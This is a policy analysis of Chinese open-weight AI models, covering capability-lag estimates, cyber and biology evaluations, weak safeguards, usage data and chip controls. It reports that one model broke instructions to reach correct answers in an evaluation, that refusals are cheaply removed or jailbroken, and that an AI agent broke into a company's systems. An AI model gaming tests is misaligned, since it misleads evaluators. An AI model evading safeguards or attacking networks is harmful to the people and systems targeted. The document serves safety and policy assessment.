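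GLM-5.4, which Z.ai published on 23 November, is the only release that looks leaner. It is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. It came out four days after the rule took effect, so Z.ai must have developed the design earlier. Its parameter count is also a poor guide to compute, since a model can use the same parameters more than once for each token. Z.ai evidently did not regard GLM-5.4 as a replacement for GLM-5.5, which is to have about 3 trillion parameters.

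So far, the labs have responded to tighter access mostly with delays and a search for more chips. Moonshot is trying to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers. Tencent prepaid about 86 billion yuan ($12 billion) in the quarter, apparently in large part for computing power, which took its free cash flow from plus 16.9 billion yuan to minus 69.1 billion. The companies would not need to do this if they could easily replace chips with better methods. But a few weeks is too little time to invent much, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of overseas access, which has not happened. If Kimi K4 takes less compute than K3 and still keeps up with the American labs, the efficiency claim will be much better supported.

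## Tests of how close the open models come to the frontier

The spread claim depends on the quality of the models Chinese labs have already published, which longer gaps between releases would not affect. Testers usually measure how far these models are behind the frontier by their capability lag, the time between a leading closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. Recent estimates range from two to ten months.

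### How to calculate a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first scored at least as high. It uses an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over several years. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 93 days (about three months) earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (about six months) earlier. The best closed model available by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

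The lag also depends on when one measures it. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same score, and once the weights were public, nobody could withdraw the capability. No better open model had come out by early December, so the best downloadable model then matched a score that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in an open model's score can change its lag a lot. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, has 149.9 points for general capability, and Kimi K2.6, released 13 days later, has 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.0, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. K2.6 beat GPT-5, so its lag is counted from the release of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and is only five months. The two lags differ by three months because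 of a 1.7-point difference in score, but Epoch AI's margin of error for each model spans about ten points.

Epoch AI's own estimate of the average lag in the first months of 2026 was four months, shorter than either. But Epoch AI also compares the average gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months may be too low.

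### What the American government's testers found

The US Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls, also tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates", so CAISI's conclusions are worth checking against those of testers with less at stake.

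CAISI's next test, of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, also gave uneven results. The model scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and did slightly better than GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament. But it solved only 40% of Cybench, a set of security puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. That was no better than DeepSeek V3.1 had done.

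In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks, six of which appear below. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
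| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard security puzzles | 32 | 46 | 71 |

CAISI combines such results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460 points between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 multiply the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4-Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

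CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was eight months behind the frontier because its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek could choose which scores to publish, whereas CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it can't have picked the ones on which V4-Pro did badly.

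Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, a lag of six months. Z.ai had claimed that the model fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, both much newer than GPT-5.2. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4-Pro and well below even Opus 4.6.

CAISI's price comparisons support the efficiency claim slightly more. In September 2025, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. But prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how efficiently a lab runs its models.

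### Offensive cyber capability

Testers have measured cybersecurity better than any other dangerous capability. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One part used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

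The other part was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which is more worrying than its average. The best publicly released closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable model, as long as failed attempts go unnoticed. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's result is evidence of a threat to small, poorly defended networks and much weaker evidence of a threat to well-defended ones.

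That month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also estimated the lag. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network. AISI is cautious about the larger gap on long attacks because it has few simulated networks and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as a lack of security skills.

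The next open models were considerably stronger. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had it attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had already published fixes for flaws in those versions, but the fixes had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks for about $1,000 of compute each.

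In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders five months earlier because of its hacking ability. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. They claim that both models can build complete attacks without human help, but this would not make the two equally good. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

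AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports the latest official result. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the open model lagged by about five months.

### Safeguards and biological misuse

A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, monitor use and ban customers, but these protections don't come with downloaded weights. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. Tests that leave the refusals in place therefore measure only the minimum a determined user could get from the model.

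Even by that lenient standard, the results are poor. In 2025, when CAISI used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models answered 8%. GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical exploit-development tasks without saying they were malicious. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method. The same methods failed against Anthropic's protected models.

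Labs can also try to make a model less dangerous before releasing it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro and cut hacking data before publishing the weights. In principle, this is harder to undo than refusal training, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never had. But K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Attacking a network relies heavily on general programming and planning skills, which Moonshot would not want to remove.

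There is much less evidence about biological misuse. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI. The test placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. These results are good evidence that the safeguards are weak, but they don't establish how much the model would help somebody with no laboratory experience, who would also need materials and practical skill.

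### Why the estimates disagree

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, combines 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research group METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can do by how long they take people. Mozilla estimates that open models can do tasks of a given length 4.4 months after closed ones. In its calculation, the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open ones can.

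| Estimate | Capability | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 (2 at release) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Leading models | 4.4 |
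| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 |

Some of the disagreement arises because Raschka tested a newer model than CAISI did. The choice of tests also matters. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 in October on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. This put it two points above Fable 5.1, which it only matched on Raschka's index.

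The lag may be longer on private tests partly because labs tune their models to public ones, or because the answers to public tests end up in the training data. Either would raise a model's score without making it much better at anything else. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because V4-Pro also did badly on CAISI's security puzzles, which are public. The private tests may also be harder in a different way. V4-Pro did best on short questions with a single right answer, and worst on puzzles and long pieces of work.

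Distillation could produce a similar pattern, since a distilled model may do worse on problems unlike those it learned from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why K3 failed on the hardest exploits. That is plausible because American labs block much exploit work in their public models, which would leave a distiller few examples. Nobody has tested this explanation, and K3 may have been a weaker model overall.

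A model can also score too high by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 carried out real multistage attacks but in a separate evaluation reached answers by breaking the instructions. A tester who looked only at the answers would have overrated it. AISI, by contrast, made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

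Nearly all these estimates leave out models that American labs have not released to the public, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, while the best model on general release, GPT-5.5, scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, K3.1 Pro was five months behind the true frontier in early December, not three. Chinese labs also finish their models before they publish them, so the gap between the labs' internal models could be smaller than five months. Network defenders care more about how long they have a capability before anyone can download it. For limited releases like Mythos Preview, that period starts well before the public launch.

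### Has the lag narrowed since 2023?

Open models' lag behind the frontier was much longer in 2023. In a SemiAnalysis comparison that combines four tests, Meta's Llama 2, then a leading open model, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not OpenAI's best model. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. But GPT-4o was seven months old by then, and OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model.

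Since then there has been no steady trend. Raschka measures each lag on the day the lab published the weights, and gets 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Llama's lag was among the shortest, and Meta had no shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025, and its later estimate was four. According to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025.

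The gap has recently narrowed most clearly in cybersecurity. AISI measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, compared with four to seven months in July 2026. Its December tests suggest that the gap has "broadly held" since then. Mozilla's figures suggest further narrowing, because the length of tasks that open models can do doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, though, and short trends like this one often don't last.

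The gap in ability can change even when the lag in months stays constant. On Epoch AI's index, the best closed score rose about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026. It rose another 15 by November, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A model four months behind the best was about 4 points worse at the earlier pace and is about 9 points worse at the later one.

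### Which capabilities are near the frontier

Open models come closest to the frontier on mathematics and science questions with definite answers. GLM-5.2 scored 98% on the Stanford tournament problems, compared with 95% for Mythos Preview, and 91% on the graduate science questions, compared with 93%. But these tests have become too easy to separate the best models, so they don't show how the models compare on research. The gap is wider on routine software repairs, where GLM-5.2 scored 75%, GPT-5.5 scored 81% and Mythos Preview scored 90%.

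If "near-frontier" means a lag of about half a year or less, open models are also near-frontier at attacking weakly defended networks. They are probably near-frontier at building attacks from published security fixes too, which GLM-5.3 did cheaply. They were not near-frontier at the hardest exploit development in July, when K3 failed at it completely, and GLM-5.3's success with Firefox does not show that open models have caught up with the best closed ones.

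Open models are further behind on long, unfamiliar software projects and abstract puzzles. V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 each scored little more than half what GPT-5.5 did on PortBench, and V4-Pro was proportionally about as far behind on ARC-AGI-2. Open models also trail by about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which describes a test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In biology, GLM-5.2 appears close to the frontier on test questions, but nobody has shown how close any open model comes in helping with practical laboratory work.

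## Who uses the open models, and on what hardware

A published model spreads capability only if people can run it or find a company to run it for them. Nobody tracks who does. Commonly quoted usage figures come from downloads, adapted versions and paid traffic, and many of them mostly reflect models far smaller than the near-frontier ones.

### What a download counts

The chairmen of two House committees put the Chinese share of downloads from the leading website for open models at 41% over the preceding year in a joint report of 20 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest such website, published the same figure in March. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. The chairmen's figure was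 therefore about nine months old when they used it.

China's share of downloads depends on which models are counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers popular new models and gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion of the 2.04 billion downloads (56%), and the American ones had 723 million (35%). China's share is higher in this count partly because it leaves out image generators and search tools and assigns every model to a country. On the website as a whole, about half of all-time downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country.

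None of these numbers counts users. In Lambert and Brand's data, a download is any request to the server that holds a model's files. Software companies run automatic tests that may fetch the same small model many times a day, and bots add more requests. But a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it for years. Cloud companies keep their own copies too, and some Chinese users get models from a different website, ModelScope. Lambert and Brand find that downloads follow the same trends as other usage data, so they are a reasonable way to compare model families, though a poor way to estimate how many people use one.

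Download counts also provide little information about near-frontier models, because most downloads are of much smaller ones. According to Hugging Face's August figures, summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%. One small model for comparing the meanings of sentences was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Even among the language models in Lambert and Brand's data, about three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all models from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

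Companies' own download totals need even more care. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, which would come to about 0.9 billion over six months. Growth since February may explain some of the difference, and Alibaba may count more kinds of models or more websites. Its total therefore can't safely be compared with the 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta that Rai takes from Hugging Face.

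### Adapted versions and paid traffic

A derivative is a model made by training or repackaging an existing one. Making one usually takes more effort than an automatic download, so it is better evidence of interest. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026, or over 200,000 counting every model with Qwen in its labels. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448, 2.6 times Meta's total, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's own figure that month was over 300,000.

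Lambert and Brand use a stricter definition of derivatives that leaves out repackaged files and anything with five downloads or fewer. By this measure, the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone had 69%, which left about 1% for all other Chinese models, including those from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. People mostly adapt models small enough to train on a few chips.

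Large models matter more in paid traffic. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, counts tokens, which measure use more directly than downloads do. The Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1%, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model it had released the month before. These figures cover only the ten most popular open models each month and leave out use by companies that deal directly with a host or run a model themselves.

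They also leave out closed models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla estimate that open models handle 20% of tokens but receive 4% of revenue. If Chinese models handled 73% of those open-model tokens, they would handle about 15% of all tokens, though the 73% and 20% figures come from different dates and perhaps different groups of users. By Mozilla's numbers, a token from a closed model also brings in six times as much revenue as one from an open model (96/80 divided by 4/20). So most paid use still goes to closed models, even though open ones are much cheaper.

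### Africa, Southeast Asia and other regions

All the national shares above are based on where a model's developer has its headquarters, not where its users live. There is much less evidence about the users. Hugging Face says people tend to use models from their own region most, partly because those models handle local languages better. Rai reports that Alibaba supplies Qwen through its cloud to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa, but gives no numbers for either region.

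Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Much of this is probably use of DeepSeek's free chatbot, which the company could offer just as easily without releasing the model's weights. A student who can't pay for an American subscription benefits more from the free app than from a 700-gigabyte file of weights. Open weights matter more to a bank or ministry that wants to run a model on its own machines or worries about losing access, as Anthropic's foreign customers did for a time in June 2026.

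Washington would particularly like to exclude some users of the open models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese military procurement records that the House committees examined. One tender was for DeepSeek in a cyber training facility, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee also cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. Such an attack depends on open weights only if the attacker runs a private copy of the model instead of using DeepSeek's online service.

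### American companies and the House report

The House committees obtained documents and briefings from three American companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. Customers had no way of knowing this until an independent developer worked it out. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

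Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely the models are used. Download counts are too, since Airbnb needs only one copy of a model to answer 80,000 messages a day.

These three cases show that established companies trust Chinese models with real work, but not how many companies do, because the committees chose them as "illustrative, not exhaustive". DoorDash's figure may also be less impressive than it sounds, because it includes any model family that cost at least $5,000 to run. Twenty-five families could have cost as little as $125,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of that size. Slashdot, quoting CNBC, reports that Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the start-up Lindy have praised Chinese models for cutting costs.

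The chairmen compare the models with equipment from Huawei, which small American phone networks bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. DoorDash's evidence doesn't fit this comparison well. The company said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Changing a model may mean repeating some training and testing, but it doesn't require replacing equipment on cell towers. The comparison is stronger when a model passes into other products under a new name, as Moonshot's did at Anysphere, because a company may not know that it has something to replace.

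*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and have the government test them systematically. This ban would reduce the government's own exposure but would not remove anyone else's access to the weights.

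American AI companies worry instead that open models will take their customers. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Mozilla's figures support this more for usage than for revenue, 96% of which still goes to closed models. Cheap open models could nevertheless limit what closed labs charge for routine work such as summarising support calls.

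### How much memory a large model needs

To find how many bytes of memory a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per parameter and divide by eight. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, needs 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and 500 at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat, though less in models trained for it, like DeepSeek-V4.

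Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, and Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000 each. Two of them, for $80,000, hold the 4-bit model and leave 76 gigabytes for the key-value cache. DeepSeek-V3 needs 9 gigabytes of cache for a 128,000-token document, and at that rate two B300s could work on about eight such documents at once. The 8-bit version needs four B300s, for $160,000. With H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, the 4-bit model would need four and the 8-bit version eight.

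| Model | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Chips for the 4-bit version | Rough price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 GB | 4 GB | One ordinary gaming card | Under $1,000 |
| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 32 GB | 16 GB | One 24 GB gaming card | $1,500 |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Two B300s | $80,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Five B300s | $200,000 |

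These prices exclude the rest of the server, the electricity and someone to maintain it. Suppliers also usually sell B300s in servers of eight, and the chips alone would cost $320,000. A company or university can afford that, but hardly any individual can.

The same arithmetic can also check the download figures. Lambert and Brand record 11.7 million downloads of Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 by late May 2026. If each download had gone to a different person with two B300s, those people would own 23 million B300s, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make only 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds this year. Nearly all the downloads must therefore have another explanation, such as repeated requests from the same companies, automated traffic, or people looking at the files without ever running the model.

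People who can accept slow output can run open models without accelerators. Volunteers convert large models for llama.cpp, free software that also runs on ordinary processors and memory, and The AI Wire reports conversions of models with up to about 2.8 trillion parameters. To write each token, the machine must read every active parameter from memory. K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters per token, or 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so a server that reads 400 gigabytes a second from memory could write at most 25 tokens a second. With a dense trillion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the same server would have to read 500 gigabytes per token and would write less than one token a second.

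Mixture-of-experts makes the largest Chinese models usable on much cheaper machines, but 25 tokens a second is slow for an agent. At that speed, a task that takes a million tokens of output would run for 11 hours, and reading long documents on an ordinary processor would add much more time. This might suit someone who wants private answers to a few questions, but not someone who wants to attack many networks at once.

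### Owning, renting and asking a host

Renting removes most of the cost. In late November, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, so two cost about $14 an hour, or $115 for an eight-hour day. A small company or a criminal group can easily pay that. The cloud company knows who is paying and can close the account, but it does not normally see what a customer's software is doing.

Most people who use the largest open models pay a host by the token rather than run the models on their own or rented machines. The host can read their requests, block them or stop offering the model, much as the provider of a closed model can. But many companies can host the same open weights, so a customer whom one host turns away can try another, perhaps in a country with different rules. A closed model is available only from its developer and the few companies the developer has chosen.

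Only people who run models on their own hardware are outside any host's control, such as the Chinese military project with its isolated network. Not all of these users are dangerous. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with closed models, which refused. The staff completed the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

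According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes a test that reduced the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, far less than the price of one B300. Only one person has to pay this, because anyone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

Smaller distilled versions need much less memory still. When DeepSeek published R1, which has 671 billion parameters, it also released several Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's answers. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version needs 16 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, compared with about 336 for R1, so it fits on a gaming graphics card. By May 2026 it had 24.7 million downloads and R1 had 24.8 million. DeepSeek reported that this Qwen version solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8%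 for R1.

That is a very good tradeoff for a machine costing a few thousand dollars, but contest problems make small models look more capable than they are. The problems are short and have definite answers, and a model can learn to reason through them without knowing much else. A model with a twentieth of the parameters can store fewer obscure facts, and this result doesn't suggest that it could carry out a 32-step attack on a network. Distillation also takes time, so the models that run on gaming cards have a narrower range of the abilities that large models had some months earlier.

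### What people would have used instead

Demand for open weights existed before Chinese models became popular. In Lambert and Brand's data, Mistral had most of the downloads at the end of 2023. The majority then shifted to American models, led by Llama, and later to Chinese ones. Developers can switch models quickly, as they did when Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. If the Chinese models had never existed, many of their users would presumably have picked another open model.

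They would have lost little among small and medium models. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Llama-3.1-8B has more downloads than any Qwen model of its size, even though Meta has stopped updating the family. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models lead their size classes. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age, according to Lambert and Brand. Airbnb could probably have built its support assistant on one of these models, perhaps at a slightly higher cost.

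Users of the largest models had fewer alternatives to Chinese ones. Only two of the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters are Western, and both are versions of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024. The best American open model came tenth in the ranking that the House committees used, behind six Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, released eleven days after the committees' report, narrowed the gap with the Chinese models. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is six months behind the closed frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind, so without the Chinese models, the best open model in early December would have been about three months further behind.

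This calculation assumes that American companies would have published the same models anyway, which is doubtful. OpenAI released gpt-oss after DeepSeek's success, and The AI Wire reports that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters in 2026 are built on Chinese models. Without Chinese competition, Meta and OpenAI might have had less reason to release open models. On the other hand, Llama might have kept its users, and Meta might have kept investing in it. Some developers would have paid for a closed American model, whose provider can monitor their use, and others would have found the price too high and used less AI.

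## Does open release defeat the non-proliferation case for chip controls?

Anyone who supports chip controls as a way to keep dangerous AI in few hands has to answer the objection that the controls have done the opposite. The argument runs as follows:

1. American chip controls led Chinese labs to train efficient models and publish the weights.
2. The published models give dangerous capabilities to many people who would otherwise lack them.
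3. The controls do not prevent at least as much proliferation in other ways.
4. So the controls increase the number of people with dangerous AI, which they were supposed to reduce.

Critics tend to leave out the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because a policy can cause some proliferation and still prevent more.

Different people defend different parts of this argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, come closest to defending the first premise. They suggest that the United States may have lost its lead faster by "forcing China to build a cheaper, open, self-sufficient stack", which China then gave away. Their evidence is that Chinese models caught up during three years of tightening controls, and that Chinese open models came to handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter. But this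 doesn't show that the controls caused either development. Graylin and Rosenwasser are also worried about American leadership, not about how many people have dangerous AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, has the same focus. It thinks openness keeps China close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints", as The News International reports.

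Some of the best support for the second premise comes from people who want to keep the controls. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. However, their example is a Chinese open model that matched an American one from five months earlier, a lag only one month shorter. Criminals' use of the models is more informative. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions are evidence of interest, but not of successful attacks.

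### Would the labs have published stronger models sooner?

The labs would probably have published their weights even without the controls. Z.ai released weights before the first controls, and DeepSeek had chosen open release while it could still buy the H800. With plenty of chips, both would probably have trained stronger models and released them earlier. Moonshot has forecast that losing its overseas compute could delay Kimi K4, which supports this because the open weights would be delayed too.

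The best answer is that a lab with plenty of chips might have stopped releasing its models. Moonshot's founder said that a leading lab has little reason to release its model. If that is right, controls that hold Chinese labs slightly behind also lead them to keep releasing their models.

By a rough calculation, lifting the controls would on average spread capabilities sooner if Moonshot had a better than even chance of keeping its models open. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The calculation assumes that Moonshot would have caught up completely without controls, and it leaves out the other Chinese labs for now. Everyone would then get each capability about three months sooner if Moonshot still published its models, but about three months later if it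 closed them, because people would have to rely on Ergo.

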